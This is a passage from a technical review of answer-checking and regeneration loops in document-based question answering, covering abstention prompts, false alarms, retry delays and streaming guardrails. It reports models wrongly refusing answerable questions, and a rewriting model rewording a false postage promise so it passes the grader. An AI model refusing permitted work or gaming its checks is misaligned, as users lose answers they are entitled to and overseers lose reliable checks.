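The ban also leaves the model with less basis for rejecting a wrong passage. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a false answer and gave them to three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) with instructions to use only the passages and to abstain if these were insufficient. The models still answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with what the model remembered cut the answer rate to 13.3%. However, with good passages, that comparison also discarded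 about half of the models' correct answers.

Using the model's memory as a check therefore has a large downside, at least in small models. The shop could instead let the model report a suspected error in a separate field that only staff see. This would keep the useful objection without putting an unsupported claim in the answer.

### Letting the model say that the documents don't answer

The second request should state that the model may decline to answer, even if the first request already did. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on those questions fell to zero.

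The wording affects how often the model declines questions it could have answered. Setiawan's models could always abstain, which was one of two permitted values in the output. For questions whose passages contained the answer, adding a rule to abstain when the passages were insufficient lowered the share they answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. The rule helped Phi-4-mini on one dataset, where the share of questions it answered when the evidence was missing fell from 26.7% to 1%. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, that share was already below 4%, so there was little room for improvement.

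Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the answer rate on misleading passages only from 41.6% to 37.8%. The models also declined 5.3% of the well-supported questions they had answered correctly under the simpler rule.

When a question has several parts, letting the model leave one out is safer than making it answer all or nothing. The blender customer can learn about the 30 days even if the passages don't explain how to start a return. The fixed phrase also makes it clear when the model is declining to answer. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, one setup never cleanly refused any of the ten unanswerable questions in a run and mostly hedged instead. Whether that setup looks cautious or careless depends on whether a hedge counts as declining or as an answer.

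### Why not use the strict prompt first?

If stricter instructions produce better-supported answers, sending them in the first request would avoid a second call. That request could include the general rules to use only the passages and to decline questions they don't answer. Lines that name failed claims can only be added after the model has written a draft.

Moving these rules into the first prompt makes sense when unsupported claims can do serious harm or the check misses many of them. A strict first prompt applies to every answer, including those the check would wrongly pass. It also saves customers from waiting for a second draft when the first would otherwise have failed.

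General rules don't remove the need for a check, though. *RH-RAG*'s writer already had an instruction not to introduce unsupported information, and adding the checker's loop still raised the scores. If software can enforce a rule, that is more reliable than a firmer instruction. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered questions by searching for documents and opening them. With a stricter prompt that banned answering before reading a document, the share of HotpotQA runs in which it read nothing fell from 21.8% to 12.4%, but accuracy stayed at 79.6%. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on a second dataset and rose by 3.2 on a third. When software enforced the reading step on HotpotQA, only 0.3% of runs skipped it and accuracy rose to 82.8%.

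Extra rules can also backfire. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* added general rules to prompts for 30 questions about supplied documents. Qwen 2.5 7B's passes fell from 26 to 9, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 19 to 22. An answer passed if it had its citation and the expected terms, so these figures measure compliance more than whether the documents supported the answers. Still, Qwen's drop is large enough to justify testing a strict prompt on the model that will receive it.

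The main argument against using a strict prompt from the start is that it can turn good answers into refusals. In 3,000 attempts with good passages, Setiawan's rule turned 378 answers into refusals. About 205 of these answers had been wrong and 173 had been correct, judged by exact wording. If the shop applied such a rule only to the fifth of its answers that failed the check, the other four-fifths would be unaffected. If the check works, the flagged answers would also contain more errors than average, so refusing one would be less likely to lose a correct answer.

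The survey *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls a system hard-grounded if it must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim when adequate evidence is missing. It notes that such systems are easier to audit but may answer less when the search fails or the check is unreliable.

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) measured this loss with 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. The Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center, covered 31 of them. The researchers built chatbots that drew on that website, on Google results or on no sources. The prompt told the model to use the supplied context and, if it didn't know the answer, to "just say that you don't know". Clinicians classed an answer as a hallucination if it was false, lacked evidence or risked medical harm.

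| Model and sources | Answered, covered by the website (of 31) | Answered, not covered (of 31) | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer website | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4, Google | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 28 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-4, no sources | 31 | 31 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5, no sources | 31 | 31 | 25 |

Restricting GPT-4 to the cancer website eliminated hallucinations but left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. GPT-4 was right to decline 31 of those, because the website had no answer. The other nine were avoidable refusals, and they made up 29% of the questions that the website covered.

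On the covered questions, the restricted GPT-4 gave more answers without hallucinations than the unrestricted one, 22 compared with 19. On the rest, it gave none, while the unrestricted version gave 20, along with 11 hallucinations. GPT-3.5 answered eight more of the covered questions than GPT-4 did with the same website, but produced two hallucinations. GPT-4's caution may be better for cancer advice, but a shop might prefer more answers, even with some hallucinations.

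The study varied the sources but not the strictness of the prompt, so it measures the drawbacks of a tightly restricted system, not the effect of stricter wording. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that faults in the search or the index may explain the nine missing answers. Both models are also old.

Newer tests still find wrongful refusals. In *MARO*, a Qwen-based setup with a strict refusal instruction correctly declined all ten unanswerable questions but also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of those cases, the search had found the supporting evidence, which suggests that the instruction caused the refusal. The other refusals followed failed searches. Over-refusal isn't confined to small models. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B declined 12.0% of answerable questions, Llama-3.1-8B declined 21.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9%.

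The benefit of a strict first prompt depends partly on how many questions the documents can't answer. With the refusal rates from *MARO*, correct refusals would outnumber wrongful ones only if more than about one question in six were unanswerable. A medical service might accept a higher share of wrongful refusals because a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

For most document systems, the first prompt should ask the model to answer from the passages and say briefly that it may decline, as in the shop's example. The second prompt should add the failed claims, any new evidence and the stricter rules. A team that wants to start with the stricter rules should test both versions on the same labelled questions and count lost correct answers as well as unsupported claims. If the stricter version does better, the team has to set the threshold again, because the base rate will have changed.

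## What false alarms do to correct answers

When the check wrongly flags a correct answer, the model regenerates it with the stricter prompt and may get it wrong. If this happens to many correct answers, even a small chance of making each one wrong can cancel out the loop's repairs. Accuracy below means the share of answers that are right by each study's own standard, which may be support from a document or a match with a known answer.

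### Late, thinner, wrong or refused

In the earlier false alarm, the check flags a correct mention of a receipt because the shop's help page uses the phrase "proof of purchase". The second draft can then turn out in four ways.

| Outcome | Second draft | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "You can return it within 30 days with a receipt." | Gets the same answer later |
| Less detail | "You can return it within 30 days." | May arrive without a receipt |
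| Wrong | "You can return it within 30 days, and you don't need a receipt." | Has the return refused |
| Declined | "Our help pages don't say." | Contacts staff or gives up |

Ordinary accuracy figures reflect wrong answers and usually declined ones, but rarely details lost in regeneration. Support scores can rise when an answer loses a detail, so a team that watches only those scores may see an improvement while customers are getting worse answers.

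### When the damage outweighs the repairs

The repair rate is the share of caught errors that the second draft puts right. The damage rate is the share of wrongly flagged answers that it makes wrong. The loop then changes accuracy by

net change = (error share × recall × repair rate) − (correct share × false-alarm rate × damage rate)

Errors that the check misses drop out, because the loop leaves them alone. So do caught errors that stay wrong.

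Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong and its check has the recall (0.858) and false-alarm rate (0.271) of the RAGTruth verifier. Those two rates are for single claims, and the other inputs are invented for illustration. If the loop repairs half of the errors it catches, the gain is 0.05 × 0.858 × 0.5, or 0.0215. If it damages 5% of the wrongly flagged answers, the loss is 0.95 × 0.271 × 0.05, or 0.0129, and accuracy rises by about 0.9 percentage points. If it damages 10% of them, the loss doubles and accuracy falls by about 0.4 points. The gain and loss are equal when it damages 8.3% of them.

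The same condition can be written in terms of precision. The loop raises accuracy only if

precision > damage rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

In the illustration, precision is 14%, or six false alarms for every correct flag. The repair rate therefore has to be more than six times the damage rate.

A check that catches far fewer wrong answers can still lead to higher accuracy if it rarely flags correct ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions without documents and then judged its own answers. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so as a check it would have a recall of 0.32 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. With a damage rate of 10% and the other illustrative inputs unchanged, this check would raise accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas the more sensitive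 check would lower it by 0.4. At a damage rate of 5%, the more sensitive check would give slightly higher accuracy. In the experiment, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered a second time.

### Damage in reasoning tasks

Most measurements of harmful changes come from mathematics and logic, where researchers know the right answer and can compare it with both drafts.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested whether a model should check every answer or only some. They gave Qwen3-4B the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model finished 1,281 answers within its length limit, and 95.7% of those were right. When it had to check all 1,281 answers and repair any that failed, accuracy fell to 94.6%. Accuracy stayed at 95.7% when a small classifier chose which answers to check.

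The other 38 answers had hit the length limit. Only 15.8% of them were right at first, and checking raised this to 52.6%. Over the whole set, checking everything left accuracy at 93.4%, because it fixed as many answers as it broke. The selective method checked 3.0% of the answers, reached 94.5% accuracy and caused no harmful changes.

The classifier succeeded largely by detecting answers that had been cut off, which is much easier than detecting wrong ones. Dip and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got the same accuracy by doubling the length limit and skipping the check. A document system should therefore handle cut-off answers separately. The software already detects when an answer has hit the limit, so it can have the model finish without using a support score.

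Checking did more harm on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. The second pass changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and corrected only about 1.8%. In their logs, the researchers saw the model replace some correct answers after inventing an error or reinterpreting the question.

In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) give the model worked examples of its past mistakes. Before deployment, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini) explains and corrects the base model's errors on training questions, and the software stores the results in a "reflection memory". For each new question, the software retrieves the three most relevant entries, and the base model uses them to judge its own answer. If it judges the answer wrong, or the software finds the model too uncertain, the model answers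 once more from scratch with the same entries in its prompt.

With GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, the reflection memory damaged 4.48% of the correct answers and fixed 38.63% of the wrong ones. ST CoT, a comparison method that tells an uncertain model to think further, damaged 13.95% and fixed 8.77%. Final accuracy was 64.0% with the reflection memory and 39.6% with ST CoT, slightly below the 41.25% that GPT-3.5 scored with ordinary worked examples. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's own judgement with a perfect check, the method damaged no correct answers and accuracy reached 68.6%.

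*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on competition mathematics that uses two checks. One substitutes the final answer back into the problem's conditions, and the other follows the reasoning from the start. Both can use software for exact calculation. The system revises an answer that fails either check and accepts it only when the same version passes both.

The researchers ran 170 problems through seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models. Of the 1,190 first answers, 647 were wrong and 543 were right. BiVerify fixed 261 of the wrong answers but made 22 of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%.

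In Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*| five models reconsidered every answer without outside feedback.

The damage depended heavily on the task. On SAT, a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. The figure reached 13.25% on two sets of harder questions, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam.

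Those percentages are shares of all answers, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. The 13.25% is for Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH's multiple-choice questions. The model initially got only 35% of them right, so it lost 38% of its correct answers.

The table converts results from all four studies to the same basis. Its last column gives the share of first answers that would have to be wrong for the number of answers fixed to equal the number damaged, assuming the rates of fixing and damage stay the same.

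| Method and model | Task | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers damaged | Errors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection memory, GPT-3.5 | GSM-Hard | 38.6% | 4.5% | 10% |
| ST CoT, GPT-3.5 | GSM-Hard | 8.8% | 14.0% | 61% |
| BiVerify, seven configurations | Competition mathematics | 40.3% | 4.1% | 9% |
| Checking everything, Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 7.5% | 7.8% | 51% |
| Reconsidering, Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 19.6% | 37.9% | 66% |
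| Reconsidering, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, other questions | 9.4% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Reconsidering, Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 73.7% | 0% | 0% |

The reflection memory and BiVerify worked well because more than half of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, either would lower accuracy by about two points in a system with 5% errors. The rates would probably change with the questions, but BiVerify's own results are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its thinking mode started at 88.8% accuracy, and BiVerify didn't change that. The six older revision methods in the comparison each raised average accuracy across the seven configurations but lowered it for this one by 0.6 to 7.0 points.

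Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each type of BBEH question can be verified. The gain from reconsidering was larger where verification was easier, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Checking a 30-day limit against a one-line policy is fairly easy, while deciding whether a medical guideline applies to a particular patient is much harder.

### Damage to answers checked against documents

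Equivalent measurements for document systems are scarce. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counted edits to answers that annotators had marked clean, but could not show which edits did harm. The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, in which Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed individual claims through a correction loop and compared the results with the guidelines by hand.

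GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. Three runs with each of four search configurations produced 1,920 final answers.

The checker refuted 606 claims in the first round. Only 284 were real errors, while 235 agreed with the guidelines and 87 followed a different source or a different version of a guideline. Many claims recurred across runs. Merging the repeats left 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct wrongly refuted claims.

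| What happened to the claim | Real errors (59) | Wrongly refuted (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker or narrower | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 |

The damage rate for wrongly refuted claims was therefore 20%, twice the higher figure in the illustration. With only 75 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 30%. Another 23% of the claims lost content. Masimov and colleagues attribute the damage to the checker, because once it refutes a correct claim, the rewriting model has to fix something that isn't wrong. The model can introduce an error or weaken the claim until it passes the check.

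This loop still did more good than harm. With a repair rate of 64% and a damage rate of 20%, it needed about 24% of its flags to be real errors to break even, and 47% were. Errors were fairly rare. A doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims suggests that about 5% of all claims were wrong at first, with a wide margin of error. Precision was still high enough because the checker wrongly refuted only about 2% of the correct claims. If it had wrongly flagged 27.1% of them, as the RAGTruth verifier did, the same repair and damage rates would have made the answers worse, even with that verifier's higher recall.

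The false-alarm rate was low partly because the loop rewrote only claims that the passages contradicted and left unverifiable ones alone. The shop can't simply copy this rule, because its passages don't contradict the promise of free postage. It could still treat the two labels differently, for instance by requiring stronger evidence before rewriting a claim that the passages don't mention.

In the final answers, the checker still refuted 49 claims that were actually wrong. Rewriting had introduced 17 of them, or 35%. The 49 claims appeared in 32 answers, giving the study's headline error rate of 1.7%. That rate leaves out errors that the checker accepted. The doctor's review puts those at 3.2% of accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers, so the true error rate is probably much higher.

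Varshney and colleagues' web-search repairs had a damage rate of only 3.06%, much lower than in this study. Damage may be more common with medical guidelines than with short articles, because a small change to a threshold or a patient group makes a claim false.

*Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale* (2026), from a research group at Scotiabank, is closer to the shop's loop because its first drafts came from retrieved passages. Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions three times each, with five mostly relevant passages per question. In one condition, the model criticised and revised every draft, and the share of citations whose passage supported the sentence fell by 9.37 percentage points. The model tended to treat its own criticism as a request for more material, which made answers 39% longer across the study.

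In another condition, the software regenerated only the 40% of drafts that shared the fewest words with the passages, using a fixed message to reread the documents. Citation precision rose by 2.08 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share of answers containing the expected short answer hardly changed, though gains in some answers could have offset losses in others.

The researchers read the nine cases in which a blinded judge preferred the original draft. In three, the new draft hedged or denied evidence that was in the passages. Two new drafts lost facts, two confused the order of facts, one credited a claim to the wrong passage, and one was slightly weaker in style and content. None added an unsupported claim. A fixed, restrictive message therefore seems to shift the errors from invented material towards lost detail and needless refusals, although nine cases are too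 few to estimate rates.

The same loop gained 7.09 points on a second set of questions with 15 passages of mixed relevance. That result needs some caution because the study also reports a gain of 6.74 points for drafts that were not selected for regeneration, which is hard to explain if the software left them unchanged.

Larger models also benefit from a second pass over documents, but the published averages don't show how many answers improved or whether any got worse. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3 to answer questions about long public documents. When a checker found that part of the question was unanswered, the software searched again and regenerated the answer. Mean accuracy rose from 3.77 to 4.19 out of 5. New evidence from the second search probably accounts for part of the gain.

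### Asking a second checker

The most direct remedy is to regenerate fewer correct answers. A second checker can review each flagged answer, and the software regenerates the answer only if both checkers flag it.

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 606 refuted claims, using the same prompt and passages as the first checker. It also refuted 234 of the 284 claims that were real errors, but only 113 of the 235 that the first checker had wrongly refuted. Requiring both checkers to refute a claim would have removed 52% of those false alarms and 18% of the correct flags, raising precision from 47% to 61%. The second checker would also have passed 20 of the 44 instances in which correction did harm.

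Applying those proportions to the illustration with 5% errors lowers recall from 0.858 to 0.707 and the false-alarm rate from 0.271 to 0.130. At a damage rate of 10%, the loop would then raise accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.4. The extra delay affects only flagged answers.

The second checker repeated nearly half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps partly because both were OpenAI models reading the same passages. A model from another company might repeat fewer. Changing the search also helps distinguish real errors from false alarms, though less reliably. Of the claims refuted under all four search configurations, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those refuted under only one.

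BiVerify revises an answer if either of its two checks flags it, rather than only when both do. This usually catches more errors but raises more false alarms. It worked in mathematics because adding the second check to the reasoning check increased the number of answers fixed from 210 to 261, while the number damaged stayed at 22. A document system whose flags are mostly wrong should require both checks to agree before it revises an answer.

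### Keeping the first answer

The software can also keep the first draft unless the second proves better. A slightly higher score is weak evidence of that, because the software rejected the first draft for its low score, and some low scores are just noise in the checker. A second draft of the same quality will therefore often score higher.

The shop can measure this noise by having a model paraphrase a sample of drafts without changing their meaning, then scoring both versions. A new draft should replace the original only if its score is higher by more than the usual gap between a draft and its paraphrase. It should also keep every claim that passed the first time, because otherwise a vague answer could replace the original.

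In the receipt example, this rule would choose the first draft over a second draft that drops the receipt. But it won't choose the first draft if the checker wrongly rejects it with high confidence and the second draft contains a well-supported error about something else. The rule works best with a second checker, which can clear the first draft. If both checkers reject the first draft, it should not go to the customer just because the second draft is no better.

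*Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) applies a similar idea to text scanned from old documents. A language model corrects the scanning errors, and a separate filter reviews the changes. If the filter rejects a change, the system restores the original text. The filter works block by block, so it can keep a good correction in one place and undo a bad one elsewhere. This addresses the familiar tendency of correction systems to change too much when the input has few errors.

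The wording of the second request can make the model more willing to keep a correct answer. Dip and colleagues compared prompts on 2,000 mathematics problems. Asking Qwen3-4B to continue from its first attempt and revise it as needed changed 2.35% of all answers from correct to wrong. Asking it to run at least two specific checks, and to keep the answer if they passed, reduced that to 1.20% and fixed slightly more errors. The line about claims that a passage supports, in the shop's second request, serves the same purpose.

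### Editing only the failed claims

Limiting the rewrite to flagged claims protects the rest of the answer, but it does little for a correct claim flagged by mistake. In the cardiology study, the loop targeted only claims the checker had refuted, and a fifth of the correct claims refuted by mistake became wrong.

Models often need an explicit instruction to leave the rest of an answer unchanged when they fix part of it. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this in code repair, where a model may fix a bug but also rewrite working lines around it. Telling open models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary edits and improved correctness in the model families tested.

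Regenerating the whole answer can work better for reasoning tasks. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct its earlier solutions on GSM-Hard, accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 64.0% when it started afresh. A mistake early in a calculation affects everything after it, so keeping the old text can keep the mistake. The claims in a returns policy, however, are mostly independent, so the shop has little reason to rewrite the 30-day limit because a remark about postage failed the check. An answer that calculates a refund from several rules is more like the mathematics problems and may need full regeneration.

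The team should also record how often unflagged sentences change. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns when Stav and colleagues asked it to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. If the shop's model rewrites nearly everything when asked to fix one claim, the software can insert only the revised claim into the first draft.

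## Retries, delay and answers that still fail

A retry makes the customer wait for a second answer and gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass the check. Both effects grow with each attempt, so the developer has to limit the attempts and decide what the customer gets when the last one fails.

### How long customers wait

Let A be the time the model takes to write an answer, C the time the check takes, and p the share of first answers that the check flags. Every customer waits for one answer and one check, and the flagged share waits for a second of each. With one retry,

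average delay = (A + C) + p × (A + C)

If an answer takes 4 seconds, a check takes 0.5 seconds, and the 30% of answers that are flagged are each regenerated and checked once more, the average time is 4.5 + 0.3 × 4.5, or 5.85 seconds. *L-RAG* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for a system that searches only when the model seems uncertain. It multiplies the time a search takes by the share of questions that trigger one, then adds the time for the uncertainty check.

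In this example, 70% of customers wait 4.5 seconds and 30% wait 9, so nobody waits the average of 5.85 seconds. The 9-second waits are the ones that make people give up or ask again. If the flags are independent, someone who asks five questions has an 83% chance of at least one 9-second wait.

Teams therefore often set a limit on the 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of answers don't exceed. Here it is 9 seconds, and it would still be 9 if the check flagged only 6% of answers. To fit two answers and two checks into 5 seconds, each answer could take no more than 2 seconds, which would be hard for many systems. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that always retrieved 20 passages and, even without retries, met a 5-second limit only 30% of the time. Choosing the number of passages separately for each question raised this to 95%, but the share of exactly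 correct answers fell by two percentage points.

The same formula gives the cost if A and C are prices instead of times. A small entailment model adds little, but a large reasoning model used as a judge can cost nearly as much as generating the answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work through chains of arithmetic, and a yes-or-no check of a step used 87% as many tokens as solving it. If a check costs 87% as much as an answer, a loop that flags 30% of answers costs 1.3 × 1.87, or 2.4 times as much as a single answer.

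### Measured delays

Published measurements from deployed retry loops are rare. The most detailed are in *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant that builds playlists on the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music. The assistant retries when its search finds too few songs or songs that don't fit the request, not when a support score is low. It passes the suspected cause back to the planning step and allows two rounds of retries.

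The researchers ran 298 test requests three times each. Melo retried in 5.8% of sessions. The median session took 26.0 seconds without a retry and 15.9 seconds longer with one. At the 99th percentile, the difference was 29.2 seconds. Of the retried sessions, 59.1% eventually passed Melo's own check and the rest ran out of rounds.

Some retried sessions passed the check but still gave poor results. In a manual review, 77% of the recovered sessions had kept the core of the request, so only about 46% of retried sessions ended well. One user asked for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers. Melo found nothing, so it loosened the request and returned 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock, silently dropping the decade, language, tempo and female singers. A grounding loop can similarly pass its check by leaving out the part of the question that was hard to answer.

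The test set deliberately contains many difficult requests, so 5.8% is not the rate in live traffic. Wang and colleagues also report that the median delay over all requests was 28.4 seconds without retries and 32.5 seconds with them. Slowing 5.8% of sessions should hardly change the median, and the formula predicts that the average would rise by only about 0.9 seconds. Most of the 4.1-second difference probably comes from variation between runs.

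Do Rosario and colleagues tested three ordinary commercial document systems and measured median response times of 7 to 12 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for a model without retrieval. They attribute most of the difference to retrieval. If they are right, a retry that reuses the passages already retrieved could take much less time than the first answer.

The check itself is usually quick. In *Stop Trusting Your RAG Pipeline*, an engineer's account of an assistant for payroll and personnel questions, Vekariya (2026) reports that the entailment check takes 300 to 500 milliseconds per response and all the other checks together take under 200.

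More elaborate designs take longer. *MODE-RAG* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about videos using retrieved text. When the model seems uncertain, the system sends the question through five specialised steps, and a final check can send a weak answer back for a deeper search. The average time per question rose from 18.5 to 26.2 seconds, while a language model's rating of how closely the answers matched the video rose from 2.34 to 3.23 out of 5. Half the test questions came from the most uncertain cases in a larger collection, so ordinary traffic would probably need the extra steps less often.

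### Why the answer can't stream freely

Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it, so the customer starts reading almost at once. A loop that checks whole answers cannot do this. In the example, the first words appear after 4.5 or 9 seconds, which makes the loop feel slower than the average delay suggests.

Guardrail tools let developers choose between speed and safety, and their defaults differ. According to *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guardrails library finishes every check before showing any output by default. In its streaming mode, the checks run while the text appears, so the user may briefly see text that fails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and can block only later ones. In NVIDIA's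 *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, developers must turn on streaming for checked output, and the tool then sends each 200-token chunk to the user before checking it. If a chunk fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user has already received that chunk. Developers can change one setting to have each chunk checked before it is sent.

Checking in chunks works for blocking but works poorly for regeneration. Suppose the online shop has already displayed the parts of the answer about the 30-day limit and the receipt when the check flags the claim about free postage. The software can't replace the whole answer without the customer seeing it change. It could hold back each sentence until it passes and repair only those that fail, as EVER did, which recovers part of the speed. The checker then has to run many times per answer and judge each sentence without seeing the ones that follow.

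Vekariya sends some answers immediately, then a correction a few seconds later if the check finds a contradiction, but holds answers about payroll calculations, tax rates or regulations until the check finishes. The shop could do the same, but a correction only helps a customer who is still reading. A safer way to fill the wait is to show the titles of the help pages as soon as the search returns them, since the model didn't write those.

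### More chances to pass

Suppose the model keeps producing unsupported answers to a question, and each check independently catches 85.8% of them. The chance that three checks in a row catch the error is 0.858³, or 63.2%, which leaves a 36.8% chance that an unsupported answer gets through. That chance would be 14.2% with one check and 53.5% with five.

Checking the same draft three times has the opposite effect. If the checks are independent and the software follows the majority verdict, it catches 94.5% of unsupported drafts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated checks of one answer, which can make the verdict more reliable, from drawing new answers until one passes, which is a form of search.

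Zhao and colleagues give the formulas for a loop that retries until an answer passes. Let e be the chance that a draft is unsupported, m the chance that the check misses it, and f the chance that the check flags a supported draft. If all attempts are independent,

chance that a draft passes = e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f)

unsupported share of accepted answers = e × m / chance that a draft passes

average number of attempts = 1 / chance that a draft passes

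The table compares a loop that declines to answer after one failed check with one that retries without limit. It uses the RAGTruth verifier's error rates for single claims (m = 0.142 and f = 0.271) as if they applied to whole answers.

| Chance that a draft is unsupported | Questions given an unsupported answer, no retry | Questions given an unsupported answer, unlimited retries | Average attempts with unlimited retries |
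|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 16.3% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 12.8% | 63.7% | 5.0 |

Retrying is worthwhile for easy questions. It raises the share that get a supported answer from 69% to 99%, and increases the share that get an unsupported answer by only 0.3 percentage points. For hard questions, most of the answers that retrying adds are unsupported.

Hard questions also make up more of each successive round, because the easy ones pass early. Suppose 90% of the shop's questions are easy, with a 5% chance of an unsupported draft, and 10% are hard, with a 90% chance. Then about 3% of the answers accepted in the first round are unsupported, rising to 6% in the second and 13% in the third. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code generation, where programs with hidden bugs can pass their tests. The share of false passes rose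 with the number of attempts for both Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller Code Llama 7B. Those models are old, but some questions are still much harder than others for newer ones. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic tests, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied so sharply between steps that a single rate did not fit the data.

These calculations assume that the second request is no better than the first. A request that names the failed claim or supplies a missing passage should lower e. If it does, the loop will do better than the table shows. If the passages don't contain the answer, e stays high unless the model declines to answer.

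### When the same error comes back

Attempts are rarely independent. If the check passes a promise of free postage because a passage mentions postage in another context, it will probably pass the same promise in every draft. If it correctly flags the promise and the model repeats it, the check will probably flag it again. If errors and verdicts repeat perfectly, retries accomplish nothing, and the chance of a miss stays at 14.2% however many times the loop runs.

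Feedback can also make later misses more likely than they would be if the attempts were independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites prompts and allows three attempts after each kind of rejection. The rewriting model has access to the objections to its earlier drafts, which helps it fix them but can also lead it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. In the shop's loop, the model might replace "return postage is free", which fails, with "postage is covered under our returns process", which passes even though the customer could read both as the same promise.

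A correct answer can fail repeatedly for the same reason. If the verifier's false alarms were independent, only 2% of correct answers would fail three checks in a row. But if the verifier always rejects "receipt" when the page says "proof of purchase", every draft that mentions a receipt will fail. With errors like this, all of the 27.1% of correct answers that are wrongly flagged could end up with no accepted draft. Repeated failure is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In the cardiology study, eight of the 14 claims that kept failing through the last round were not errors.

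In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models repeatedly check their own answers to questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered, judged its answer in a fresh conversation, and received the verdict and explanation before answering again. After five rounds, average accuracy had fallen from 41.20% to 38.58%.

The main problem was that the models accepted too many of their own mistakes. In a single check, they accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. Over the five rounds, 87.67% of initially wrong answers were wrongly accepted at least once. Only 1.5% to 5.9% of these answers, depending on the dataset, ended up corrected. All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

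When the models answered again without seeing their wrong answers, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a smaller comparison, each answer was checked nine times, and the majority vote still accepted about 76% of the wrong answers. Those checks ran at temperature zero, where repeated runs barely differ, so the nine votes were far from independent.

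Jin and colleagues then tested a more specific check. The model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and decides which answer the observation supports. With this check, accuracy after five rounds was 41.27%, almost the same as at the start. The check prevented the loss of accuracy but produced no real gain, and it took about nine model calls per answer.

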